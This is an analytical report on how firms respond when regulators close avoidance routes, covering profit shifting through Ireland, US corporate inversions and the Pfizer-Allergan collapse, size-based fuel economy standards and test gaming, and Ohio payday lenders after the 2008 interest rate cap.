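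Hodge, in *The "Missing Profits of Nations" Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, objected to an earlier draft on different grounds. He argues that patents and software are real capital and expensive to create, so a country that holds them should show high profits and low wages. Some of the countries on the list also offer special low rates on patent income, which he regards as ordinary tax competition. The reply to his first point is that US firms had only 8 percent of their foreign subsidiaries' research workers in havens in 2014, so most of the capital came from elsewhere. Hodge himself cites a European study which found that special patent rates usually attract patents without attracting inventors. If so, the two sides disagree about whether governments should mind but agree on the only point required for the perturbation test, that firms put patents where the tax is low.

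### Lower tax bills and fuller treasuries

Irish corporation tax receipts rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to €28.1 billion in 2024, and foreign multinationals paid 84 percent of the 2023 total (Cronin 2025, *More revenue and more concentration*). Receipts rose partly because the firms' worldwide profits grew and partly because they moved intellectual property to Ireland from places with no tax, so the increase does not show that the firms lost. Ireland's stock of such property grew from €34 billion in 2014 to €338 billion in 2023.

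Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues' figures for 2019 show how a haven government can gain much more tax than a firm loses. Havens like Bermuda, where companies do little besides book profit, taxed that profit at an average of 1.4 percent. Havens with real offices and factories, like Ireland, taxed it at 8.3 percent. If a company moves $100 of profit from the first kind of haven to the second, it pays $6.90 more abroad. If it owes the US minimum tax, it can subtract 80 percent of that, or $5.52, from its US bill, so its total tax rises by only $1.38. The US Treasury bears most of the cost of the Irish gain, and the share of the company's profit in havens does not change.

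The United States took in more profit too, mostly as royalties. According to Coffey's *Opening Statement* (2022), royalties from Ireland to the United States averaged €8 billion a year in the five years before 2020, then reached €53 billion in 2020 and €90 billion in 2021. By 2024 they were over €114 billion. Boller and colleagues studied 30 large US companies that the press or congressional testimony had linked to Ireland. They found that the extra domestic income did not bring a matching increase in domestic tax, largely because of the export deduction. The deduction explained 31 percent of the gap between these companies' effective tax rate and the 21 percent statutory rate in 2021–2023, and 42 percent in 2023 alone.

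Industries differed in the route they took:

| Share of the gap below the 21% rate, 2021–2023 | Technology | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Export deduction | 38% | 12% |
| Low tax on foreign income | 44% | 78% |

Drug companies reported about 90 percent of their earnings abroad. Boller and colleagues suggest this is because drug companies have more foreign factories, which made the old exemption for buildings and equipment worth more to them. The 2025 law removed that exemption, so its effects will test this explanation.

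They also note that Apple and Microsoft claimed little of the export deduction and probably gain more from keeping intellectual property abroad. But Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues list Microsoft among six companies that brought theirs home. Microsoft may have moved only some of it, but neither study establishes this.

Before the reform, the 30 companies' effective rate was 10 to 17 points below the US rate, depending on the year. Afterward the gap narrowed, but the effective rate also fell because Congress had cut the statutory rate by 14 points. The companies' low tax since 2018 therefore comes partly from new structures that replaced lost savings and partly from the rate cut, which they would have received by doing nothing.

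| Question | US multinationals as a whole | Alphabet, Facebook and other firms that moved licenses to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rules block? | Untaxed profit in Irish companies run from havens, and postponing US tax | The same |
| What result were firms after? | Low total tax on profit from foreign sales | The same, with fewer disputes over where profit belongs |
| What replaced the old route? | For most, existing haven subsidiaries; for some, Malta or Irish allowances | US-held licenses, with the export deduction |
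| How fast? | Advisers had the Malta version within weeks; the totals had barely moved by 2020 | Alphabet moved five years after Ireland's announcement and two after the US reform |
| How fully? | Unknown; the haven share of foreign profit stayed near 50%, but the US minimum tax now applies to it | Alphabet's license income went from about 10.5% to 13.1%, a recovery of between 0 and 82% depending on the Irish rate assumed |
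| At what cost? | To firms, fees and the one-time tax on past profits; to the US Treasury, credits for tax paid elsewhere | To Alphabet, about 1.6 points on its effective tax rate; to havens such as Bermuda, the lost royalties |

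## Corporate inversions and the successive US rules against them

Google and the other companies that moved profit in and out of Ireland remained American, so until 2017 they owed US tax on foreign profit when they brought it home. Some companies tried to avoid this tax by putting themselves under a foreign parent company. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), defines a corporate inversion as a merger after which US law treats an American company as foreign, although its old shareholders own more than half of the combined company. The earliest inversion CBO found was in 1983, when McDermott, an engineering company, moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston.

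Between 2004 and 2016 the US government blocked one way of inverting after another but always left some other way open, so the sequence works as a repeated perturbation test.

### What an inversion was worth

An inverted company generally owed no US tax on its later foreign profit. It could also use foreign profit it had already earned and kept abroad. If a foreign subsidiary paid $1 billion to its US parent, the parent owed US tax on it. After an inversion, the subsidiary could lend the $1 billion to the new foreign parent, which could pay it out to shareholders. Tax advisers called this a hopscotch loan because the money jumped over the US company.

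The third gain came from interest. The US company could borrow from its new parent and deduct the interest at the US rate, while the parent paid tax on that interest at a lower rate. A group with a US parent could rarely do this, because the US immediately taxed most interest earned by the group's foreign subsidiaries.

Inversions also had costs. Shareholders usually owed capital gains tax when they swapped their shares, even if they had no wish to sell, and an inverted company could lose government contracts.

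### The 2004 law and the business-activity test

At first a company could set up a subsidiary in Bermuda and have the subsidiary acquire it, with almost no change to the business. Congress ended these "naked" inversions with the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which made the tax treatment depend on how much of the merged company the old US shareholders own:

- At 80 percent or more, the United States taxes the merged company as if it were American.
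- From 60 percent to just under 80, the company counts as foreign, but it cannot use tax credits or past losses to reduce the US tax on gains from moving assets abroad.
- Below 60 percent, the law does not treat the deal as an inversion at all.

Congress applied the law to deals completed after March 4, 2003, so companies could not avoid it by rushing to complete deals before it passed. Inversions had already slowed in 2003 because companies expected such a law. They stopped briefly after it passed and resumed in 2005.

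Companies with substantial business in the new parent's country were exempt from the tests. Congress had not defined "substantial", and a Treasury regulation at one point accepted 10 percent of the group's worldwide activity. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle 2021), a report for Congress, lists three companies that used the exemption to move to Britain: the insurance firm Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan. Drilling in the North Sea may have helped the drillers qualify. In 2012 the Treasury raised the requirement to 25 percent, which very few companies could meet.

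The other way was to merge with a smaller foreign company. Eaton, a US manufacturer, announced in 2012 that it would buy Cooper Industries and put the combined group under an Irish parent, with Eaton's shareholders owning 73 percent. Eaton expected the merger to save $535 million in 2016, including $165 million in tax. Cooper was itself an American company that had inverted before the 2004 law.

### Dividends, cash and the 2014 notice

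A merger partner had to be large enough to bring the US shareholders' stake below 80 percent, or better, below 60. If a US company worth $70 billion joins a foreign company worth $30 billion, its shareholders get 70 percent. Suppose that before the merger it pays them a special dividend of $26 billion. It is now worth $44 billion, and their stake is

44 / (44 + 30) = 59.5 percent.

The shareholders have lost nothing because they hold the $26 billion in cash, and the merger no longer legally counts as an inversion.

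In September 2014 the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that they would disregard such dividends. The 2004 law had already told officials to disregard transfers made mainly to avoid it, but they had to judge the purpose of each transfer. The IRS's *Rules Regarding Inversions and Related Transactions* (2014) uses a numerical test instead. For each year in the 36 months before the merger, it disregards whatever the company paid out above 110 percent of its yearly average over the preceding three years.

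If the company in the example had been paying $1 billion a year, $1.1 billion of the $26 billion counts as ordinary. Officials add the other $24.9 billion back to the company's value, and the stake becomes

68.9 / (68.9 + 30) = 69.7 percent.

A dividend paid four years before the merger would escape this formula, but few companies know that early whom they will merge with.

The same notice dealt with the opposite trick of choosing a foreign partner whose size came largely from cash and other liquid assets. If these make up more than half of the foreign partner's property, the shares that represent them don't count in the calculation. In the notice's example, this raises the US shareholders' stake from 76 percent to about 90 percent, and the merged company becomes American for tax purposes. The notice also made hopscotch loans taxable for companies in the 60 to 80 percent band.

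Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, responded to the new restrictions by dropping its plan to pay for its merger with foreign earnings, but it still inverted and kept the other gains. Other companies arranged their mergers so that the US shareholders owned less than 60 percent of the combined company, a level at which most of the restrictions did not apply.

A second notice, in November 2015, dealt with companies that put the merged group's parent in a third country with better tax treaties or looser rules than the foreign partner's own. The IRS's *Additional Rules Regarding Inversions and Related Transactions* (2015) gives the example of a new parent that issues 65 shares to the US company's owner and 35 to the foreign company's owner. Under the notice, the 35 shares no longer count, so the US owner's stake rises from 65 percent to 100 percent (65/65). Companies could still merge with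 a partner in a country they liked if the partner was big enough.

### Pfizer and Allergan

The drug company Pfizer had found such a partner that same month, after failing to agree on a merger with Britain's AstraZeneca in 2014. Its $160 billion deal with Allergan would have moved its principal executive team to Ireland but kept its global headquarters in the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Merger of Pfizer and Allergan collapses*. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56 percent of the combined company.

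Allergan was large partly because it had bought American companies. It began as Actavis, a US company that inverted in 2013 by merging with an Irish one. Actavis then bought Forest Laboratories for $25 billion in 2014, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank, and in 2015 it bought the original Allergan and took its name. Each purchase made with shares enlarged the Irish company, so its next American partner could be larger.

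On April 4, 2016, the Treasury changed the ownership test to leave out a foreign company's stock to the extent that it came from acquiring American companies in the previous three years, according to *Treasury Issues Inversion Regulations and Proposed Earnings Stripping Regulations* (2016). In an example on the legal news site Mondaq, a foreign company worth $100 issues another $100 of stock to buy two American companies, and then $150 to buy a third. The third company's shareholders own 150/350, or 43 percent, of the combined company. Excluding the stock issued for the first two purchases raises their share under the test to 150/250, or 60 percent, which is just enough to make the deal an inversion.

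The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness calculated that the rule would raise the Pfizer shareholders' stake from 56 to about 70 percent. That would require the rule to exclude around 45 percent of Allergan's stock, which is plausible given Allergan's history.

Two days later, Pfizer (2016) announced that the companies had ended the merger because of the Treasury's actions. Pfizer paid Allergan $150 million for its expenses. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Treasury Guidance on Corporate Inversions* (2016) notes that the earlier notices had not announced this particular rule, so neither company seems to have expected it. Allergan's chief executive, in remarks reported by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, said that the government had built a temporary rule "to stop this deal".

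The withdrawal is better evidence of a tax goal than the merger plan was. Pfizer could have wanted Allergan for its products, but those were the same on April 6 as on April 3, and only the tax treatment had changed.

Pfizer could still have become an Irish company under the new rule, because at 70 percent the merged company would have counted as foreign. But it would have fallen in the 60 to 80 percent band and lost tax-free access to Pfizer's old foreign earnings, which stood at $73 billion in 2012. That day the Treasury also proposed treating some loans from a foreign parent as stock, which would have removed part of the tax savings from interest. Pfizer could also have waited, because by the end of 2018 Allergan's American purchases of 2014 and 2015 would have been outside the three-year window. In 2017 Pfizer's chief executive said that large deals were on hold while Congress considered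 tax reform.

### How many companies inverted, and what the others did

| Period | Completed inversions |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 1 |
| 1994–2013 | 48, including 6 in 1999, 3 in 2001 and 7 in 2012 |
| 2014 | 4 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 | At least 6 |

These are CBO's counts, except the 2014 figure, which comes from subtracting its totals. The counts leave out bankruptcies and private equity buyouts, which would add 13 cases through 2015. One passage in CBO's report gives 6 for 2015, but 7 fits the overall total of 60.

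Counts of inversions show little slowdown after the 2014 notice, though Reuters' *Tax inversion deals saved U.S. companies $45 million on average* (2017) says that inversions largely ended in 2015. The change was mostly in the size of the companies. Ten companies with about $300 billion of assets proposed inversions in 2014 before the notice, and together they were larger than all 48 that had inverted from 1994 to 2013. Only four of the ten inverted. The notice did not cause all six cancellations, since the AstraZeneca talks failed for other reasons and the drugstore chain Walgreens had already given up in August, citing public and political pressure.

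Foreign companies bought three of the six that canceled. A takeover has much the same tax effect as an inversion, because the parent ends up abroad, but the American shareholders lose control, and the new owners are more likely to move operations out of the country. If the three companies sold themselves for the tax savings, they gave up a lot to get them. But three is a small number, and the companies might have been bought anyway. Another 14 companies proposed inversions between the 2014 notice and January 2017, and 11 had completed them by the end of 2016.

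CBO also estimated that tax as a share of earnings fell by an average of 15 percentage points in the year after inversion for companies that inverted before 2004, and by 6 points for those that inverted later. If the later companies would also have saved 15 points under the old rules, their recovery share was 6/15, or 40 percent, before the cost of merging. This figure is rough, since CBO had usable data on only 26 of 52 companies, mostly because the others had made losses. CBO also suggests that the later companies may already have cut their US tax in other ways. The figure leaves out companies that gave up on inverting, whose recovery by this route was zero.

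CBO projected that new inversions and profit shifting together would cost the government $12 billion in 2027. It did not try to separate the two because it reasoned that a company blocked from one would turn to the other.

### Closed routes and smaller gains

Irish acquisitions of US companies fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. Congress did not cut the corporate tax rate until December 2017, so the cut itself cannot explain the fall, though companies may have been waiting for it, as Pfizer was. Marples and Gravelle conclude that the Treasury's rules were an important factor. Their evidence is mostly this timing, and the rules and the tax cut both affected all large US multinationals, so there is no obvious comparison group.

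Outright takeovers help a little in separating the explanations, because the ownership tests never applied to them. Foreign acquisitions of US companies fell by 15 percent in 2016 and 32 percent in 2017, whereas they should have risen after April 2016 if blocked companies had simply sold themselves abroad. Marples and Gravelle cite Andrew Lyon's finding that foreign purchases of US companies were 25 percent lower in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before, while US purchases of foreign companies rose by 50 percent. Lyon credits the 2017 tax cut, which had made it less costly to be an American company.

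That law also penalized inversions directly. It imposed a one-time tax on old foreign profits, at 15.5 percent for profits held in cash, but a company that inverts within ten years has to pay 35 percent instead. On $10 billion of cash, the penalty is $1.95 billion.

No rule closed every route. After April 2016 the oil services company FMC Technologies merged with France's Technip under a British parent, and the gas company Praxair agreed to merge with Germany's Linde. In each case the US company's shareholders got about half of the new company. Cardtronics, which runs cash machines, announced a move to Britain under the business-activity test. Even after the tax cut, the car parts maker Dana planned a merger that would have moved its headquarters to Britain and left its shareholders with less than 60 percent of the combined company, but the deal fell through.

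The wave of large inversions therefore ended because the remaining ways to invert were no longer worthwhile for most companies. The Treasury's rules first made inverting less attractive, chiefly by requiring a much bigger partner, which meant giving up more control. The 2017 law then reduced the gain from inverting, which probably explains why companies did not keep looking for gaps in the rules.

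| Question | After the 2004 law | After the rules of 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Merging with one's own subsidiary in a tax haven | Adjusting either partner's size to pass the ownership tests, and tax-free use of old foreign profit |
| What result was sought? | A foreign parent and lower tax, with the same owners in control | The same |
| What replaced the old route? | The business-activity exemption, then mergers with smaller foreign companies | Mergers below 60 percent and sales to foreign buyers; for Pfizer, nothing |
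| How fast? | From 2005, with large deals from 2012 | 14 new proposals within 28 months, few of them large after April 2016 |
| How fully? | Roughly 40%, among companies that inverted | Unknown, and zero for Pfizer by this route |
| At what cost? | To firms, a merger and part of the ownership; to shareholders, capital gains tax | To Pfizer, $150 million; to the United States, control of some companies |

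## Car makers under size-based fuel economy standards

A car maker that wants an easier fuel economy target often has to change its cars, and researchers can then weigh and measure them to see what it did. Pfizer, by contrast, could drop its merger and go on selling the same drugs.

Congress created the US corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after an oil embargo, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the program. Each maker's vehicles have to reach a required average fuel economy, so a maker can sell models that use a lot of fuel if it sells enough that use little. For decades, every maker's cars faced the same required average, but NHTSA later made the standards depend on vehicle size. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to rewrite the program, says the strict early standards led makers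 to build smaller, lighter cars that protected people less well in a crash.

### How size sets the target

Under an attribute-based standard, a vehicle's required fuel economy depends on another of its features. In the United States this is the footprint, the wheelbase times the distance between the left and right wheels. The 2012 targets were about 36 miles per gallon for the smallest vehicles and 28 for the largest, according to *Four proposals to improve the design of fuel economy standards* (2025) from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.

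For cars between about 41 and 56 square feet, each extra square foot raised the permitted fuel use per mile by the same amount. A maker could therefore lower its target by moving the wheels apart:

| | Original car | Lengthened car |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase | 105.6 inches | 110.4 inches |
| Distance between left and right wheels | 60 inches | 60 inches |
| Footprint | 44 square feet | 46 square feet |
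| 2012 target | 34.1 mpg | 32.9 mpg |

If the extra length lowers the car's fuel economy by 0.3 mpg, the maker still gains 0.9 mpg relative to its target. For most of the 2010s, makers that missed their required average paid $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon, so lowering the target by 1.2 mpg was worth up to $66 a car. That is not much compared with the cost of redesigning a car, but a maker could add the length cheaply when it was replacing the model anyway.

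Light trucks, a category that includes pickups, minivans and many SUVs, face a looser curve. A light truck of 46 square feet had a 2012 target of roughly 28 mpg, about 5 mpg lower than the target for a car of the same size. Turning a car into a light truck therefore lowered its target about four times as much as adding two square feet to it.

Europe, Japan and China based their standards on weight, while the United States chose footprint. *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review*, an article in the Washington research institute magazine *Resources*, gives one reason for the American choice. Under a weight rule, a maker that uses lighter materials gets a tougher target, so it loses some of the benefit it would keep under a footprint rule.

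### Japan's weight steps

Japan's fuel economy target falls in steps as a car's weight rises. Suppose a car must reach 18 kilometers per liter if it weighs less than 1,200 kilograms and 17 if it weighs 1,200 or more. A 1,190-kilogram car can get the easier target by gaining 10 kilograms, but gaining 10 kilograms would not change the target for a 1,150-kilogram car. EPIC's *Fuel Standards Are Supersizing Our Vehicles* describes how makers clustered their models just above the thresholds.

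Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used this bunching to show that the regulation had made vehicles heavier. Japan changed its schedule of steps during the period they studied, and the clusters moved to the new thresholds. The government also began to subsidize cars that beat their targets. Makers could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight or both. Ito and Sallee compared cars sold in 2008, before the subsidy, with those sold in 2012 to see how the fuel economy and weight of models had changed.

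In an early draft, Ito and Sallee found that 10 percent of vehicles bunched at the thresholds, and they estimated that the average affected car gained about 100 kilograms. Heavier cars are more dangerous to people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee estimated this harm at $1,500 per affected car sold, or $700 million a year across the Japanese market. The harm estimate is less certain than the bunching itself because it depends on how much each extra kilogram raises the risk of death and on the value placed on a life.

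### Upsizing in the United States

The US curve has no steps at which vehicles could cluster, so researchers have had to estimate its effect with models of the market. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, simulated competing makers that could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration. The news site Science & Enterprise reported that they ran 21 scenarios with 473 vehicles, and that makers enlarged their vehicles in 20 of the scenarios. The simulated average footprint in 2014 rose by 1 to 16 square feet, which reduced the intended gain in fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, gives the increase as 2 to 32 percent and notes that the incentive was stronger for light trucks.

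The wide range mostly reflects uncertainty about what buyers will pay for size and speed, and the simulation can show only that makers had a reason to enlarge their vehicles. The actual increase was at the low end of the range. Between 2011 and 2022 the average footprint rose by about 4 percent, according to Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production*, while cars fell from about 65 to 40 percent of sales.

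The fall in the share of cars could account for the whole increase in footprint. Suppose cars average 46 square feet and light trucks 54. If those averages stay the same while cars fall from 65 to 40 percent of sales, the overall average footprint rises from 48.8 to 50.8 square feet, or 4 percent, without any maker enlarging a model. This makes the line between cars and trucks at least as important as the slope of the curve.

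### Turning cars into trucks

US regulations have counted a vehicle as a light truck if it can carry cargo in certain ways or drive off-road, and car makers can change their designs to meet either test. *Why US Roads Are Full of SUVs and Trucks, Part I* (2026), from the safer-streets campaign site Streetsblog USA, cites removable rear seats in SUVs and front ends shaped so that a luxury crossover, an SUV built like a car, could in theory clear a boulder. In 2004 Subaru raised its Outback slightly, which made even the sedan version a light truck. This was a physical change, like packing more tobacco into a small cigar, but most of its value to Subaru came from the new category.

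On a larger scale, NHTSA says that the separate standards led makers to almost stop producing station wagons, which count as cars, in favor of minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks. The agency was arguing for looser standards at the time, so it had an interest in blaming the old ones. But environmental campaigners who oppose the looser standards also blame the truck category, and the minivans and crossovers did have a lower fuel economy target.

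Makers have also done the reverse and presented trucks as passenger vehicles. The United States has charged a 25 percent tariff on imported trucks since the 1960s, compared with 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles for most of that time. From 2009 Ford imported its Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats and rear windows. After the vans cleared customs, contractors took out the seats and replaced the windows with metal panels, and Ford sold the vans for cargo. On a van worth $20,000, the duty was $500 instead of $5,000.

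US customs officials ruled in 2013 that Ford's imported vans were cargo vans. Ford won in the Court of International Trade in 2017, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting liability. The arrangement saved Ford nine-tenths of the duty for several years, but counting only those savings would overstate how much Ford avoided in the end. The vans are unusually clear evidence that Ford was trying to avoid the duty, since a company has little other reason to install seats and then remove them before anyone uses them.

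### What ethanol credits revealed about cost

From the 1990s, makers could also earn credit without changing a vehicle's size by building flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on gasoline or on E85, a blend of mostly ethanol. The formula treated these vehicles as if they used E85 half the time and counted each gallon of E85 as 0.15 gallons. Few filling stations sold E85, so most owners used ordinary gasoline.

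A pickup that gets 20 mpg on gasoline and 15 on E85 shows how generous this was. On E85 it counts as 15 / 0.15 = 100 mpg. Averaging the gallons used per mile gives

1 / (0.5/20 + 0.5/100) = 33.3 mpg.

*Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) uses the credits for vehicles that can run on E85 to estimate what it cost car makers to comply with the standards. A maker that wants to comply as cheaply as possible will use the credits until the next one costs as much as a real improvement in fuel economy. Outsiders can't easily observe the cost of a real improvement, but they know that making a vehicle able to run on E85 costs roughly $100 to $200.

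Suppose a maker sells 100 of these pickups and converts one for $100. This raises the fleet's average from 20 to 20.08 mpg and costs an average of $1 a truck. At that rate, raising the average by a full mile per gallon costs about $12 a truck. Anderson and Sallee estimated this cost at $9 to $27 per vehicle, well below the $55 a maker would have paid in penalties.

The method works only for makers that used some credits but had not reached the legal limit (1.2 mpg for most of the period). A maker at the limit might have faced much higher costs for its next improvement in fuel economy. The estimate also applies to years when the standards were fairly lax. After Congress phased out the credits and the standards rose, General Motors paid $128.2 million in penalties for 2016 and 2017, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025). General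 Motors could have sold fewer large trucks or bought credits from other makers, but apparently preferred to pay.

### Laboratory tests in Europe

In 2009 the European Union adopted a limit on average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, 130 grams per kilometer by 2015, with a looser target for heavier cars. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that official emission ratings fell by 14 percent as the standard came in. Makers adopted new technology and improved their laboratory test results without matching gains on the road. They did not lower the ratings by selling smaller cars or by changing prices to steer buyers toward cleaner ones.

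Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with records of the fuel that Dutch drivers bought. In the mid-2000s drivers used roughly a tenth more fuel than the ratings implied. The gap widened steeply after the EU adopted the standard and was well over a third within a few years. For example, a car rated at 150 grams with a 10 percent gap emits 165 grams on the road. If its rating falls to 120 grams but the gap grows to 35 percent, it emits 162 grams, so a 20 percent cut in the rating reduces actual emissions by only about 2 percent.

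Makers could legally improve their test results because the rules let them choose favorable conditions, such as a warm laboratory and hard tires. Volkswagen used software that detected a test and switched on the full controls for nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant. That was illegal, so it is comparable to tax evasion rather than tax avoidance.

In most of Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained on balance from gaming of the test, even if the ratings misled them about fuel costs. Gaming the test was cheaper than improving the car, and competition led car makers to pass on part of the saving in lower prices. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions.

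### Did buyers simply want larger vehicles?

Some of the growth in the size of American vehicles would have happened without size-based standards. SUVs also took a growing share of sales in Europe, where the rules put them in the same category as other passenger cars. According to Dautermann (2026) in *Foley Automotive Update*, General Motors reported record sales of full-size pickups for the third quarter of 2026, more than a year after Congress set fuel economy penalties at zero. Full-size pickups are also highly profitable, so GM had a reason to sell them even without a regulatory incentive.

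The Japanese evidence is the hardest to explain by buyers' tastes. Buyers may want heavier cars, but they have no reason to want cars just above a threshold in a government table, or to change their preferences when the government moves it. Tastes also don't easily explain the ethanol credits, since a buyer who never uses E85 gains nothing from a car that can run on it. In Europe, a gap that no buyer was asking for opened between cars' ratings and their performance.

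US upsizing has no such marker. Simulations like Whitefoot and Skerlos's isolate the rule's effect by holding buyers' tastes fixed, so their results depend on their assumptions about those tastes. The rule covered the whole market at once, which left no exempt makers or places for a direct comparison. The evidence supports the claim that the rules encouraged makers to sell more and larger light trucks, but it does not show how much of the shift they caused.

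### The US rules in late 2026

Congress cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero in July 2025. NHTSA then issued its final rule, which took effect on November 30, 2026, according to the car news site AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026). National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* gives the agency's estimates of the average fuel economy that makers will have to reach in model year 2031:

| | Previous rule | New rule |
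|---|---|---|
| Cars | 65.8 mpg | 40.2 mpg |
| Light trucks | 45.4 mpg | 26.4 mpg |
| All vehicles | 49.3 mpg | 34.9 mpg |

Makers will no longer be able to trade credits earned from model year 2028 onward. California and a group of other states, counties and cities sued in October, arguing that the standards fall short of the "maximum feasible" level that Congress requires (L.A. Times, *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump's rollback of fuel economy rules*, 2026). Two other challenges were filed the same week.

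The rule also changes how vehicles are classified as cars or trucks from model year 2030. Three rows of seats will no longer help a vehicle count as a truck, though a new measure of its capacity for work can. To qualify as an off-road vehicle, it will have to meet all four requirements for ground clearance and for the angles at which it can climb over obstacles, whereas until then it needs to meet only four out of five. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) says that the program had led makers to make design decisions that did not match market demand.

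The Transportation Department expects the new definitions to raise cars' share of new vehicles from about 30 to about 70 percent, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수*. The Tucson and Santa Fe SUVs make up 40 percent of Hyundai's US sales. NHTSA's model projects that Hyundai's required average will rise from 34.9 mpg in 2029 to 38.5 in 2030, largely because of the reclassification.

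This would make a good perturbation test if makers still had to pay for missing the target. With a penalty of zero, C1 equals C0, so calculating the recovery share means dividing by zero. If Hyundai leaves its SUVs as they are, that will be little evidence about whether it would reroute to avoid a real cost. A maker might still redesign its vehicles if it expects a later government to restore the penalties. Dautermann suggests that if standards tighten again, makers could also use more imported parts or move production abroad. CAFE averages a maker's domestic and imported cars separately, so moving a reclassified SUV into the imported group could help the domestic average.

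| Question | Japan's weight steps | US light-truck category | European emissions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Selling cars below the fuel economy set for their weight | Selling thirsty passenger vehicles without offsetting them | Selling cars with high rated emissions |
| What result was sought? | Compliance with less fuel-saving technology | Compliance while selling larger or thirstier vehicles | Compliance at low cost |
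| What replaced the old route? | Extra weight, just past a threshold | Designs that count as trucks | Better test results without equal gains on the road |
| How fast? | Within a few years of a new schedule | Over decades | Within a few years of the 2009 rule |
| How fully? | Unknown; about 10% of vehicles bunched | Unknown overall; about 5 mpg off the 2012 target for a vehicle of 46 square feet | Unknown; part of the 14% fall in ratings |
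| At what cost? | To other road users, an estimated $700 million a year | To makers, design changes; to the public, more fuel burned | To makers, little; to the public, extra emissions |

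## Payday lenders after state interest rate caps

A strict interest rate cap removes almost all of a payday lender's income, so the lender usually cannot accept the cost and carry on, as a car maker can when it pays the penalty for missing its fuel economy target. A payday loan is a small loan, usually a few hundred dollars, due on the borrower's next payday. The borrower leaves a post-dated check or lets the lender debit a bank account.

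The usual price is $15 per $100 for two weeks. As an annual percentage rate (APR), which includes fees, that is

15/100 × 365/14 = 391 percent.

Under a cap of 28 percent, the most a lender can charge for the same loan is

100 × 0.28 × 14/365 = $1.07.

Zinman (2008), in *Restricting Consumer Credit Access*, found no compelling evidence that payday lenders make excess profits at the usual $15 fee, since store costs and bad loans use up much of it. A lender subject to a state rate cap therefore has to close, sell something else, or find a way to lend outside the cap.

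### Ohio's 2008 cap

From 1996, Ohio let check-cashing businesses make payday loans under a special license. They could charge $75 on a two-week loan of $500. In 2008 the legislature replaced this law with the Short-Term Lender Act, which capped the APR at 28 percent, including fees, and set a minimum term of 31 days. Opponents forced a referendum on the repeal of the old law, and voters upheld the repeal that November. *Payday Lending in Ohio* (Schiff 2022) reports that no lender took out a license under the new act for almost ten years.

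Lenders turned to two older laws instead. The Small Loan Act was one. The other was the Mortgage Loan Act of 1965, which originally covered only second mortgages but by 2008 also allowed unsecured loans. Both let lenders add fees to the interest. Phillips (2010), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, an analysis for the Ohio legislature, gives the number of licenses before and after:

| License | June 2008 | May 2010 |
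|---|---|---|
| Check-cashing lender (the old payday license) | 1,577 | Abolished |
| Small Loan Act | 11 | 515 |
| Mortgage Loan Act | 1,175 | 1,586 |
| Pawnbroker | 166 | 292 |
| Short-Term Lender Act | n/a | 0 |

State officials estimated in September 2009 that about 835 former payday locations, roughly half the number of old licenses, had moved to the two older laws.

The chain Cashland registered under the Mortgage Loan Act in August 2008, before the new act took effect and before the referendum. In December it lent a customer, Rodney Scott, $500 for two weeks. According to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Ohio Neighborhood Finance, Inc. v. Scott* (2014), the charges were $5.16 in interest, $30 for making the loan and $10 for a credit investigation. The total of $45.16 is an APR of 235 percent. Cashland would have earned $75 under the old law and $5.37 at 28 percent, so if lost income is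 the cost of the rule, its recovery share was

(45.16 − 5.37) / (75 − 5.37) = 57 percent.

Lenders recovered more of the old 391 percent APR with other loans. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, found APRs of 230 to 391 percent on loans made under the Mortgage Loan Act. Some lenders paid out the loan as a check and then charged the borrower a fee to cash it.

Cash America, which owned Cashland, announced it would close up to 139 Ohio stores, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Voters may decide fate of payday loans* (2008). Cashland later told the court that it had closed 43 stores because of the repeal.

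The license counts alone do not show that the old lenders switched. Ramirez (2018), in *Payday-loan bans*, estimated from records for 2006–2010 that the ban raised the number of small-loan licensees per million people by 156 percent, second-mortgage licensees by 43 percent and pawnbrokers by 97 percent. But Ramirez (2019), in *An examination of firm licensing behaviour after a payday-loan ban*, found that former payday branches were only 1.1 percent more likely than other branches to take out a small-loan license, and no more likely to take out a second-mortgage one. Because these figures are relative, they don't contradict the officials' count of 835, but they suggest that newcomers also entered. Cashland is better evidence of a firm changing its means, because the same company kept selling what it admitted was a similar loan.

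### The 2014 ruling

When Scott defaulted, Cashland sued him. A magistrate decided that Cashland was using the Mortgage Loan Act as a pretext, and an appeals court agreed that lenders could not use it for two-week loans. The state supreme court reversed the decision in 2014.

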